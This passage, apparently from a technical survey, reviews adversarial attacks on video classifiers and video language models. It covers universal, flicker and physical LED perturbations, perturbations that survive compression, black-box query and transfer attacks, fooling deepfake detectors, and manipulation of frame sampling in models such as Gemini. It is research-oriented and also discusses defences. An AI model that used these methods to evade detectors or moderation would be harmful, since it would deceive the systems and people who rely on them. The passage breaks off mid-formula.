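Each X is now a whole training video, N is the number of videos, and δ is the perturbation they all share. The gradient is the average of the videos' separate gradients, so whatever helps with only one video tends to cancel out. In another untargeted test, Wei and colleagues found a pattern that fooled their network on every training video and on 95.2% of the test videos.

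When the video comes from a live camera, the attacker doesn't know where the classifier will begin each clip. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) studied this problem with C3D, a network that reads clips of 16 frames. They computed perturbations for overlapping clips and compared those for the same frame at different positions. When a frame was fifth in one clip and ninth in another, the correlation between its two perturbations was only 0.39, so a perturbation made for one starting point fits another poorly.

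*Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found a similar dependence on frame order. Shuffling the frames of perturbed videos greatly weakened the attack, even though each frame kept its own perturbation. Shuffling had much less effect on the labels of unperturbed videos.

Li and colleagues solved the timing problem by training for every possible start. They used a second network, called a generator, to produce 16 frames of perturbation with changes of at most 10 levels. Before adding the pattern to a training clip, they rotated it by some number of frames, moving frames from one end to the other. This trained the generator to produce a pattern that worked in any rotation. During an attack, the 16 frames repeat in a loop, with no need for computation on the live video.

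Li and colleagues also wanted the attack to affect only one activity, since a system that mislabelled everything would attract attention. The loss therefore rewarded errors on the chosen activity and penalised errors on all the others. They use "target class" to mean the activity that the classifier should get *wrong*. Any wrong label counted as a success, so these results are untargeted.

The table shows how often C3D mislabelled the chosen activity, averaged over all 16 starting points. Jester is a collection of hand gestures.

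| Activity | Pattern trained for one starting point | Pattern trained for any starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF101) | 68.3% | 84% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 52.4% | 85.1% |
| Shaking hands (Jester) | 57.8% | 79.0% |

In the lipstick test, C3D labelled 87.5% of clips of other activities correctly, compared with 96.1% of unedited clips. Under an ordinary universal perturbation, trained without the second part of the loss, it labelled only 45.2% of the other clips correctly. The attack was fairly selective, but an operator who tracked the system's accuracy might still notice the drop.

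Li and colleagues also tried adding one still pattern to every frame, which makes timing irrelevant. On UCF101 this did about as well as the changing pattern. It made C3D misclassify 70.9% of handshake clips, but C3D then got only 54.8% of the other gestures right. They suggest that C3D can recognise many UCF101 activities from appearance alone, but that it needs motion to tell gestures apart, and a still pattern can't easily disguise motion.

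These tests used recorded clips. In practice, the attacker would also need access to the video stream. Li and colleagues assume the attacker gets it by intercepting the stream between the camera and the classifier or through malware installed beforehand.

### Flicker

Pony and colleagues reduced the perturbation to one colour offset per frame. The attack adds the same three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, to every pixel in a frame, so the edit looks like a change in lighting. For 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker chooses 48 values instead of about 2.4 million. The I3D network in the main experiments takes 90 frames as input, which requires 270 values.

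The loss used by Pony and colleagues stops rewarding misclassification once a wrong label leads the correct one by a set margin. From then on, the optimisation makes the flicker less visible. One term penalises the size of the offsets and another penalises rapid changes between frames, and the two conflict. For one juggling video, minimising size gave an average offset of 3.0% of the pixel range and an average change between frames of 4.8%. Minimising the changes gave an average offset of 7.5% and an average change of 2.2%. Pony and colleagues considered the second version less noticeable, although its offsets were more than twice as large.

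When they computed a separate flicker for each video, I3D mislabelled every video, and the offsets averaged 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 levels. A universal flicker had to be far stronger. They computed it on about 20,000 videos from Kinetics-400, which covers 400 types of action, and tested it on 5,000 others. As a control, they tried random flicker, with each offset set to either the lowest or the highest value in the computed flicker.

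| Largest offset allowed | Errors with computed flicker | Errors with random flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (13 levels) | 26.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% (26 levels) | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 15% (38 levels) | 78.1% | 34.2% |
| 20% (51 levels) | 93.0% | 48.0% |

At the strength that gave the headline figure of 93%, the random flicker used as a control made I3D mislabel almost half of the videos, so much of the effect comes from strong flicker in general rather than from the gradient. The computed pattern still caused roughly twice as many errors as random flicker at every strength.

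To remove the need for synchronisation, Pony and colleagues shifted the pattern by a random number of frames at each training step, much as Li and colleagues had done. This version caused errors in 83.1% of videos at any starting point, with an average offset of 18% of the pixel range.

All of these success rates are for untargeted attacks. The paper explains how to change the loss to aim for a chosen label and says the choice of label may affect how well a universal flicker works, but doesn't measure that effect. Reaching one particular label out of 400 is probably much harder than reaching any of the 399 wrong ones when the attack can adjust only 48 or 270 values.

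### Outside the computer

A light bulb can produce flicker, so Pony and colleagues tested the attack in a real room. A computer controlled a colour LED bulb over Wi-Fi while a person performed actions in front of a camera. I3D classified the live video twice a second. They kept the bulb at about half brightness so that it could get brighter or darker.

In one version, the researchers recorded a scene beforehand and computed a flicker for it, then used that flicker on a similar scene with the person in a different position and different clothing. After the attack began, the top label for a person ironing changed to "drawing", and after it ended, the correct label returned. Both changes were delayed because I3D's 90-frame input takes 3.6 seconds to fill with new video at 25 fps. The paper doesn't say that anyone chose "drawing" in advance.

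They also demonstrated a universal flicker, which needs no recording of the scene but is visible to people in the room. Both demonstrations are example videos without a success rate. The videos show that the effect can be produced with a real lamp and camera, but not how reliably it works under other lighting or at other distances.

Researchers now run physical tests on newer networks too. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) computes a printed-style texture for objects in the scene and tests it on real recordings and standard datasets. Its targets include V-JEPA 2 and InternVideo2, large models that learn general features from video. The paper compares the computed texture with black and random ones, for the same reason that Pony and colleagues tried random flicker. The attack again counts as successful if the model gives any wrong label.

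### Does compression remove the noise?

Hosseini and colleagues inserted pictures instead of adding faint noise, partly because they expected the codec to filter the noise out. They remarked that Google's API was robust to videos made of adversarial examples, which seemed to support this.

Video compression is likely to remove some small perturbations. Most codecs divide a frame into small blocks and describe each block as a sum of patterns, from a flat tone to fine checks. They then round the strength of each pattern, which is where most of the loss occurs. If the rounding step is 20, a strength that a perturbation raises from 40 to 43 is rounded back to 40. *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (2024) observed this smoothing when it passed images with FGSM noise through H.266, a recent video codec. The codec also needed more data to store the noisy images. The test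 measured image quality, not whether the images fooled a classifier.

The same arithmetic suggests that flicker should survive compression far better than fine noise of the same size. Random noise of 3 levels in a block of 8 by 8 pixels changes the strength of each of the 64 patterns by about 3, and rounding removes most of that. Flicker that shifts every pixel in the block by 3 levels changes only the strength of the flat tone, by 24, so a strength of 40 becomes 64 and rounds to 60.

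Codecs round values, so a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded result unchanged. The gradient through a codec is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide the attack. Attackers instead optimise over a set of smoother distortions that have similar effects.

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, measured how well this works. They attacked software that labels faces in video as "Real" or "Fake", and edited fake videos to get the label "Real". In the basic attack they minimised this loss for each frame:

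L = max(score for "Fake" − score for "Real", 0)

In the second version, at each step they averaged the loss over 12 copies of the frame, randomly distorted with blur, noise, small shifts and resizing. They then saved the videos as MJPEG, which compresses each frame separately. XceptionNet and MesoNet classify single frames, and the third detector takes seven frames together as input.

| Detector and attack | Average size of largest pixel change | Success without compression | Success after MJPEG |
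|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, basic | 1.0 level | 99.9% | 58.5% |
| XceptionNet, with distortions | 3.3 levels | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| MesoNet, basic | 1.8 levels | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| MesoNet, with distortions | 6.4 levels | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Seven-frame detector, basic | 9.4 levels | 100% | 77.7% |
| Seven-frame detector, with distortions | 15.0 levels | 100% | 100% |

Compression clearly weakened the basic attack but never stopped it. The basic attack ended as soon as it succeeded on the uncompressed frame, so its perturbations left no margin for compression. On the two single-frame detectors, they averaged only a level or two. The second version, which allows for distortions, did better partly because its perturbations were larger. When Hussain and colleagues gave both versions a change of 2 levels on XceptionNet, success after compression was 74.7% for the basic attack and 85.0% for the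 second version. Doubling the basic perturbation therefore raised success by 16 points, and allowing for distortions raised it by another 10.

They also tested the second version with H.264, a common codec for online video that compresses across frames as well as within them. At a very high compression setting, this version still succeeded on 80.4% of frames with XceptionNet and 90.5% with MesoNet.

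The figures for the two single-frame detectors are shares of frames, not of whole videos. They probably include some frames that the detector would have misclassified without the attack, since MesoNet's normal accuracy was only 77% to 90%, depending on how the fakes were made. The attack targeted the label "Real", but with only two labels, that was the only possible error. These results are therefore no evidence that an attack targeting one label out of 101 or 400 would survive video compression.

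More recent work on video language models has produced similar results. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) adds perturbations to videos to stop these models from describing them automatically. The perturbations still worked after conversion with the FFV1 codec, but this is a weak test because FFV1 is lossless. In a better test, the researchers halved the width and height of the frames, and the perturbations still worked if the optimisation had included the resizing. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, found that re-encoding at a lower resolution cut their attack's success by 48 percentage points but did not eliminate it.

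The 2017 objection therefore holds for faint noise computed without accounting for the codec, but not for all perturbations. It is still unclear why the attack on Google's API failed, since the noise may have survived compression but not transferred to Google's model. The team could have checked by compressing and decoding the videos, then testing them on the model used to compute the noise. If that model still gave the wrong labels, the codec was not the reason the attack failed.

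## What can an attacker do without the model's internals?

An attacker who can't compute gradients has two options. The first is to submit many slightly different versions of a video and use the changes in the output to work out which edits help. This can steer the video towards a chosen label, but it may take tens of thousands of queries for a single video. The second is to compute an edit on a surrogate model and try it on the target. This needs no queries, but it is much better at causing some error than at producing a particular label.

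### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can read the target label's score could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the score changes. A clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels has about 2.4 million values, so each gradient would take about 2.4 million queries, and an attack needs many gradients.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a cheaper method, natural evolution strategies (NES), which changes every value at once. The attacker makes a pattern of random noise, submits the input once with the pattern added and once with it subtracted, and compares the two scores. After n patterns, the estimated gradient is:

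g = (1/2nσ) × Σ [s(X + σuᵢ) − s(X − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Here s is the score of the attacker's label, uᵢ is the i-th pattern, σ sets the strength of the patterns, and Σ sums over all of them. Each pattern is weighted by how much it changes the score, with a negative weight if the score falls. The attacker then takes the same projected steps as in a white-box attack, using g in place of the true gradient.

In the three-pixel frame from the white-box example, the margin is 0.02a − 0.01b + 0.03c plus a constant, but an attacker without the model's internals has to estimate these weights. Adding the pattern (1, 1, −1) lowers the margin by 0.02 and subtracting it raises the margin by 0.02, so this pattern contributes (−0.02, −0.02, 0.02) to the estimate. The pattern (1, −1, 1) contributes (0.06, −0.06, 0.06). The average of the two is (0.02, −0.04, 0.04). After four queries, all three signs match those of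 the true weights, and the step formula uses only the signs.

A few dozen patterns give a much cruder estimate when there are millions of pixel values. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for unrelated ones. For n random patterns and d pixel values, the similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(n/d). With 24 patterns (48 queries) and 2.4 million values, it is about 0.003. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, measured the same value when they applied NES to every pixel of a video. Even an estimate this poor is useful, because over many steps the errors mostly cancel while the small correct part adds up.

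The effort an attack takes also depends on what the model returns. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a still-image classifier, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range (about 13 levels).

| What the attacker can read | Median queries | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The scores of all labels | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| The top label and its score | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| The top label only | 2.7 million | 90% |

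If the model returns only its top label, the target label is usually absent at first, so the attacker has no score to improve. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from an image that the model already gave the target label and gradually moved it towards the original, keeping the target label on top. When the model returned no scores, they submitted copies of the image with random noise added and counted how many kept the label. This count can replace the score, but each estimate takes many more queries.

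### Correcting a rough guess

Attackers try to describe a video perturbation with fewer numbers, because a smaller search needs fewer queries. V-BAD, designed by Jiang and colleagues, starts with a rough perturbation for each frame, supplied by three networks trained on ordinary photographs. It divides each frame's perturbation into an 8-by-8 grid of patches and uses NES to estimate how strongly to apply each patch and whether to reverse it. For a 32-frame clip, it estimates 2,048 numbers.

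The guess alone had a cosine similarity of −0.0003 with the true gradient, so it was no better than noise. After the patch corrections, the similarity was 0.0047, compared with 0.0030 for the pixel-by-pixel version, which used twice as many queries per estimate. Starting from the image networks' perturbations still reduced the number of queries. In a test on 20 activities, V-BAD needed about 50,000 queries with them and 107,000 with random ones.

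An attacker who sees only the model's top label and its score can still make the model misclassify a video, usually as a label the attacker chose. Jiang and colleagues attacked I3D and a recurrent network on UCF101, HMDB51 and Kinetics-400, changing pixel values by at most 13 levels and using up to 300,000 queries per video. Untargeted attacks always succeeded, after 197 to 3,642 queries on average. Targeted attacks succeeded on 93% to 100% of videos, after 34,260 to 84,294 queries on average. These averages exclude failed attacks. If every failure in the hardest case used all 300,000 queries, including them would raise that average from 84,294 to about 99,000.

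### Choosing frames and regions

In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) reduced the search by leaving most of the video unchanged. Their attack starts with the difference between the original video and one with a different label. It removes this difference from one frame at a time and uses the model's score to measure how much each frame matters. It then leaves the least useful frames out of the edit, limits changes to the most eye-catching regions of the rest, and searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Like V-BAD, it needs the top label and its score.

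Attacks on C3D and a recurrent network, using 16-frame clips from UCF101 and HMDB51, took a median of 8,422 to 13,312 queries when untargeted and 144,918 to 399,655 when targeted. All the attacks succeeded, partly because the paper sets no perturbation budget and starts each targeted attack from a video that already has the attacker's label. The attacks are therefore better judged by how small the edit becomes. The average change was 1.5 to 3.0 levels for untargeted attacks and 9.6 to 12.8 for targeted ones.

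Selecting key frames could also increase the number of queries an attack needed. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF101, the median rose from 207,945 queries without frame selection to 313,229 with it, because the search for key frames used many queries. When the attack selected frames and also limited its changes to certain regions, the median fell to 167,217.

### Moving one pattern around

*Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) proposed GEO-TRAP, which generates one frame of random noise and shifts and zooms it differently for each frame of the video. Each video frame adds only three numbers, for the horizontal shift, vertical shift and zoom. For 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, these and the noise frame come to about 151,000 numbers, a sixteenth of how many an attack usually has to search over. GEO-TRAP refines its gradient estimate with two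 queries at a time.

Using the same pattern in every frame makes the search space slightly smaller still, but it gave worse gradient estimates. The researchers suggest that a moving pattern disrupts the motion that these classifiers rely on. Adding rotation and skew (six numbers per frame) tended to increase the number of queries. A good search space therefore has to be small but still contain edits that affect the model.

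The attacker needs the model's scores because the formula subtracts one loss from another. The tests covered C3D, SlowFast, TPN and I3D, with a perturbation budget of 10 levels and a limit of 60,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 200,000 for targeted ones. On the Jester hand-gesture dataset, untargeted attacks averaged 521 to 3,315 queries and succeeded on 92% to 100% of videos. Targeted attacks averaged 6,198 to 41,294 queries and succeeded on 93% to 100%.

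UCF101 was harder, especially for targeted attacks on TPN, where GEO-TRAP succeeded on only 40% of videos and used an average of 141,629 queries per video, including failures. If every failed attack used all 200,000 queries, the successful ones averaged about 54,000.

The same study tested the heuristic attack under these query limits, still without a perturbation budget. The attack's targeted success rate on UCF101 was 29% to 61%, depending on the model, compared with 100% in the original paper.

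### A perturbation made of 467 numbers

TenAd, the 2025 attack by Haghjooei and Rezghi, searches far fewer numbers. It treats a video as a four-dimensional table (a tensor) whose dimensions are row, column, colour and frame. A rank-one perturbation uses one list of numbers for each dimension, and the change to any pixel value is the product of four entries:

change = row entry × column entry × colour entry × frame entry

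If the entries are 2, 3, 0.5 and −1, the pixel value changes by their product, −3. For a 16-frame clip of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, the lists contain 224 + 224 + 3 + 16 = 467 numbers, which determine all 2,408,448 changes. The result looks like a woven pattern of horizontal and vertical stripes. It can get stronger or weaker from frame to frame, or reverse, but it can't move. A sum of several such patterns is more flexible, though Haghjooei and Rezghi found that one was enough.

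TenAd was tested on C3D with frames 112 pixels on each side, for which the perturbation needs only 243 numbers. The attacker sees only the top label. TenAd fooled the model on 98.1% of UCF101 videos and 99.2% of HMDB51 videos, with an average of 22 queries. All the experiments were untargeted, although according to the paper, the method could be extended to targeted attacks.

TenAd's low query count came with very large edits. The attack had no fixed perturbation budget, and by the paper's formula the average pixel value changed by 69 levels on UCF101 and 73 on HMDB51. SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures, was only about 0.4. The paper also lists an average of 4.3 to 4.6 levels for the perturbed frames alone, but these figures are the larger ones divided by 16. TenAd perturbs all 16 frames, so the two averages should be equal.

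Haghjooei and Rezghi call the edits imperceptible and argue that pixel distance is misleading for patterns like these. For example, they report that frames looked almost the same after they added 256 to every pixel value. Ordinary video can't store a value above 255, so that result depends on how the software handles out-of-range values. Twenty-two queries leave little room for optimisation, and a strong striped pattern may confuse C3D even without the search. A test with random stripes of equal strength would show how much the search adds.

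### Learning where to look

In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), two small networks learn by trial and error which parts of a video to distort. One picks frames, and the other picks a large region in each frame and then a smaller patch inside it. The attack adds blur, noise or dead pixels to the patch, and both networks receive a reward if the video model becomes less confident in the correct label. The attack repeats this until the model's label changes, then removes any unnecessary distortion.

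The attacker needs confidence scores, and any wrong label counts as success. Against C3D, TSN, TSM and SlowFast, the attack averaged 203 to 8,710 queries on HMDB51 and succeeded on 78% to 100% of videos. On UCF101, it averaged 306 to 3,243 queries and succeeded on 81% to 96%. The perturbation had no fixed budget, but the average change was usually below 3 levels. The query counts are averages over test videos, so they appear to leave out the queries used to train the two networks. An attacker who wanted to fool the classifier on only a few videos would still need those training queries.

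### Comparing the costs

The table shows the results on UCF101, with ranges across the models that each paper attacked.

| Attack | Output needed | Largest change allowed | Untargeted queries and success | Targeted queries and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD | Top label and score | 13 levels | 784–3,642; 100% | 60,687–84,294; 93–98% |
| Heuristic attack (medians) | Top label and score | No limit | 8,422–12,940; 100% | 167,217–399,655; 100% |
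| GEO-TRAP | Scores | 10 levels | 1,547–17,716; 76–99% | 21,878–141,629; 40–95% |
| TenAd | Top label | No limit | 22; 98% | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores | No limit | 306–3,243; 81–96% | Not tested |

On UCF101, V-BAD needed 17 times as many queries to reach a chosen label as to cause any error when attacking I3D, and 108 times as many when attacking the recurrent network. The two 2025 attacks have the lowest untargeted query counts in the table, but these counts are not evidence that targeted attacks now need fewer queries.

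Comparisons between papers are unreliable. For untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF101, Haghjooei and Rezghi report an average of 71,481 queries for V-BAD, while Ramesh Babu and colleagues report 4,890. Ramesh Babu and colleagues state a limit of 10,000 queries but list averages of up to 14,160 for the heuristic attack, so that limit can't have applied to every method.

### Edits made on another model

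In a pure transfer attack, the attacker computes the edit without querying the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) states this condition explicitly. An edit can transfer because models trained on similar data learn to rely on similar evidence. Suppose the surrogate has the weights from the earlier example (0.02, −0.01 and 0.03) and the target has 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. With a budget of 8 levels, the best edit for the surrogate raises a and c and lowers b. This edit moves the target's margin by 8 × (0.01 − 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.32. The best edit for the target would move it by 0.48, so the attacker gets two thirds of the maximum effect without learning anything about the target.

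Real models can differ much more. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed untargeted perturbations of up to 16 levels on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on other image classifiers, including VGG-16, which is also a convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer.

| Method used on ResNet-50 | Errors by ResNet-50 | Errors by VGG-16 | Errors by ViT |
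|---|---|---|---|
| One large step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Momentum and averaged gradients | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

Ten small steps fooled the surrogate almost every time but transferred worse than a single step, probably because they fitted the perturbation to details specific to ResNet-50. Momentum carries part of each earlier step into the next, and the last method also averages gradients from slightly altered copies of the picture. Both techniques make the perturbation depend less on such details, but most of the resulting perturbations still failed on the transformer.

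Making the target model output a chosen label is harder than causing any misclassification. An edit that weakens "archery" on both the substitute model and the target may be enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack also has to strengthen "surfing" on the target. Two models can recognize archery from the same features and still use different features to distinguish the other 100 activities in UCF101. Ilyas and colleagues used queries instead, partly because earlier work had found that adversarial examples, especially targeted ones, don't always transfer. In their tests, Wang, Ge and colleagues use 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones.

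*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests both targeted and untargeted transfer, because untargeted success alone can make transfer seem stronger than it is. Researchers are still working on targeted transfer for images. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) use CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, as the surrogate for targeted perturbations meant to work on many images and models.

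For video, the surrogate can perform a different task from the target. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) computes perturbations on VideoMAE, a public network that learns general features from video, and tests them on systems that find when an action starts and ends. The attacker uses neither labels nor the target's outputs. Part of the loss encourages perturbations that disrupt the continuity between frames, which many video models rely on.

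### FeatureFool

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest recent test of transfer between video classifiers. The attacker takes any other video and finds the frame with the most motion. They then use a known network, such as C3D or I3D, to map the details in that frame that most influence the network's decision. They add a faint copy of this map to every frame of the video under attack, so it doesn't matter which frames the target classifier samples. The attack requires no queries to the target and no repeated optimisation.

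FeatureFool is an untargeted attack, and Tang and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work. They used 100 correctly classified videos from each of UCF101, HMDB51 and Kinetics-400.

| How the source of the map compares with the target | Success |
|---|---|
| Same design and same training collection | 70–74% |
| Same design, different training collection | 64–70% |
| Different design, same training collection | 64–68% |

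The first row is the main result, but it assumes the attacker has a network of the same design trained on the same videos, which is close to white-box access. The other two rows are better evidence of transfer. Each test used 100 videos, so the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, and the differences between the rows are uncertain. The choice of frame matters more. On UCF101 with C3D, a map from the frame with the most motion succeeded on 70% of videos, compared with 53% for a map from a random frame.

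Success also depends heavily on the strength of the map. The paper gives no numerical value for ε, but the PSNR of 28.6–30.2 decibels implies a root-mean-square change of about 8–9.5 levels. Success fell to 19–30% at a quarter of this strength and rose to 95–97% at two and a half times this strength, but the stronger map lowered the PSNR to 10–16 decibels, well below the 20-decibel guideline. Tang and colleagues also tried FeatureFool on video language models.

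### Cheaper ways in, and obstacles to queries

Exploiting the fixed sampling rule of Google's API in 2017 took far fewer queries than any of the targeted query attacks. Hosseini and colleagues needed about 25 altered copies of a video, plus a few controls, to test every frame position within one second of footage. They could then reuse the rule on every other video, and the picture they inserted determined the new label. V-BAD needed an average of 60,687 queries for each targeted attack on I3D with UCF101, and each new video would require a new search. However, V-BAD keeps every change within 13 levels and doesn't depend on a predictable sampler.

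In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues quoted a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for a commercial image filter. At that price, 60,687 queries would cost about $146, and the heuristic attack that used the most queries, 399,655, would cost about $959. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. If a service took ten seconds to process each clip and accepted one at a time, 60,687 queries would take a week. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would extend this to two months.

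In targeted attacks, V-BAD tests the model with changes of about a millionth of the pixel range or less, thousands of times smaller than the smallest difference an ordinary video file can store. Saving the video would round away almost all of these changes, even before lossy compression. A service that reports scores as whole percentages would also hide most small differences in score. The attacker would have to test larger changes, which give a less accurate estimate of the gradient. The published query counts come from research classifiers, so they are probably too low for a service that accepts only compressed files.

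A query-based attack also leaves an obvious trail of thousands of nearly identical videos. A provider could keep a compact fingerprint of each recent upload and flag customers who submit many close variants. The fingerprint would have to tolerate small pixel changes, and the provider would have to allow for editors who upload several versions of the same clip. The papers on video attacks report how many queries an attack needs, but they don't test whether a provider would notice them. A pure transfer attack would avoid this detection because the service receives only the finished video, but the attacker can't find out whether the edit works without submitting it.

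## Do video language models have the same weaknesses?

Google is closing the Video Intelligence API, which Hosseini and colleagues tested in 2017. According to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*, support ended on 14 September 2026 and the API will shut down on 14 September 2027. Google recommends that customers move to its Gemini models, which are video language models. The 2017 attack therefore matters for current systems only if they share the weakness it exploited.

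### Later versions of the 2017 service

Google had already replaced both algorithms that the team attacked. According to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence release notes*, a new label model became available in June 2018, and Google planned to retire the old one 90 days later. The new model also used the soundtrack. In the 2017 tests, changing the soundtrack had no effect on the output, so pictures of a car inserted into a wildlife film could have determined its labels even if the narrator talked about lions throughout. The new model might still have returned the label "animal" because of the narration.

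In September 2020 Google adjusted the shot detector to report fewer false boundaries "under certain scenarios", which it didn't name. It began replacing the detector on 8 October 2021. Customers had 30 days to try the new version before it became the default, and could keep using the old one for another 60 days after that. Google didn't explain in the release notes how either new algorithm chooses frames, or whether the 2017 edits still worked on them.

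### How Gemini samples a video

Cao and colleagues describe a typical video language model as having three parts. A visual encoder turns each sampled frame into features. A second network, the projector, converts the features into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes an answer based on the frames and the user's question. Unlike a classifier that averages scores, a video language model can describe different frames separately. If someone inserted pictures of a car into a film about lions, the model might answer that the film shows lions but is repeatedly interrupted by pictures of a car.

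By default, Gemini uses what Google calls static processing. The system takes one frame per second, adds the soundtrack and a timestamp for every second, and gives the model everything at once. Customers can choose a different frame rate, such as one frame every two seconds, or restrict the analysis to part of the video. An attacker may not know which settings the customer analyzing their video has chosen.

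Gemini's default sampling rate matches the one that Hosseini and colleagues inferred in 2017, but this doesn't prove that their attack works on Gemini. Google doesn't document which frame of each second Gemini takes, or whether it always takes the same one. The soundtrack may also contradict the inserted pictures. Google reports no test of the 2017 attack on Gemini, and the researchers who have attacked Gemini used other kinds of edits.

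The closest evidence is that α-Cloak succeeded in its three examples with Gemini 2.0 Flash. But in that attack, every frame the model receives belongs to the hidden film, so the result doesn't show that replacing one frame per second would be enough.

Some Gemini models also offer agentic processing, which Google introduced on 1 September 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens*. Based on the user's question, the model requests a piece of the transcript or a segment of the video. It can keep requesting more, at different frame rates or resolutions, before it answers. Google suggests trying this mode first, especially for long videos, but keeps static processing as the default.

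Agentic processing should make the 2017 attack less reliable, because the frames the model loads depend on the question and on what it has already found. It can also leave more of the video unexamined. In static mode at low resolution, the model processes an hour of video as 3,600 frames, using about 360,000 tokens in total. Google's best-case saving of 88% would reduce that to 43,200 tokens, enough for at most about 650 frames at 66 tokens each. The actual number would be lower because transcripts and reasoning also use tokens.

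If the model uses the transcript to decide which segments to load, attackers may also gain a new way to influence which pictures it receives, by altering the soundtrack. Google has published figures for the cost and accuracy of agentic processing, but its documentation includes no tests against attackers. The 2025 paper *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* showed that attackers can interfere with a related kind of sampler, which picks frames to suit the user's prompt.

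### What sixteen frames leave out

Many open models sample a fixed number of frames, often 8, 16 or 32, however long the video is. If the frames are evenly spaced and include the first and last, the gap between them is:

gap = length of video / (number of frames − 1)

This gives the 8-second gaps in the earlier example of 16 frames from a two-minute video. At 30 fps that video has 3,600 frames, so the model receives 0.4% of them. The gaps grow with the length of the video:

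| Length of video | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 17 seconds | 8 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 86 seconds | 40 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 1 hour | 8.6 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

A model that takes 16 frames from an hour of football could easily miss every goal and still write a fluent summary of the match, with no sign that anything was missing. In 2025, Cao and colleagues found that five open video language models often failed to mention harmful content that was clearly visible to viewers.

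Fixed sampling also gives a few frames great influence. The 2017 attack had to replace 4% of the frames to control everything the classifier received. If a model takes 16 frames from a two-minute video and the attacker knows which ones, replacing 0.4% of the video's frames would be enough to control its entire visual input.

An edit made for one model's sampling times may have no effect on another model. *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that some models sample frames at even intervals, some look for scene changes, and some use a learned measure of importance. Attackers who want an edit to transfer between models therefore have reason to perturb every frame.

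### When the target is a sentence

An attacker who targets a classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A language model writes free text, and many different answers can mean the same thing, so researchers have to decide which answers count as reaching the target.

The strictest approach is to choose an exact sentence. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, define the targeted attack on an image this way. The attacker minimises:

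L = −Σ ln P(yₜ | earlier words, image, question)

Here yₜ is the t-th word of the chosen sentence, and P is the probability that the model assigns to it given the words before it. Models work with tokens, which can be parts of words. Suppose the target is "a red car" and the three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The whole phrase has a probability of 9% and a loss of 2.4. If an edit raises the probability of "red" to 0.8, the probability of the phrase rises to 36% and the loss falls to 1.0.

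This loss doesn't reward the output "a scarlet automobile", even though it means the same as the target. It is also specific to one question, and an attacker often can't know what the user will ask.

Other researchers judge an attack's success by comparing meanings. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ask the model under attack to describe both the edited picture and the picture the attacker wants it to report. A second language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as successful if the rating is above 0.5.

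The second model's instructions are to look for the same main subject, ignore small differences, and accept extra information that doesn't contradict the other description. If the target picture shows a car, an answer about "a lion beside a car" could count as a success. Hosseini and colleagues would have counted it as a failure, because they required the system to return only the attacker's labels. Success rates for written answers therefore can't be compared directly with those for labels.

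Untargeted attacks are easier to judge, but researchers still measure them in different ways. Some ask the model multiple-choice questions and count how many correct answers become wrong. Others grade the model's written answers and report how far the average grade falls.

### The Transferable Video Attack

*From Pretrain to Pain* (November 2025) describes a transfer attack called the Transferable Video Attack (TVA). The attack uses a public encoder of the kind developers often build on as its surrogate, and the attacker doesn't need to know the target's task.

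The attack first passes the original video through the encoder to get features for each frame. It then changes the pixels in small steps to increase a loss with three terms. One term measures how far each frame's features have moved from their original values. Another, the contrastive term, rises as an edited frame becomes harder to match with its own original than with other frames. The third is the temporal loss:

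L = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [1 − cos(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)]

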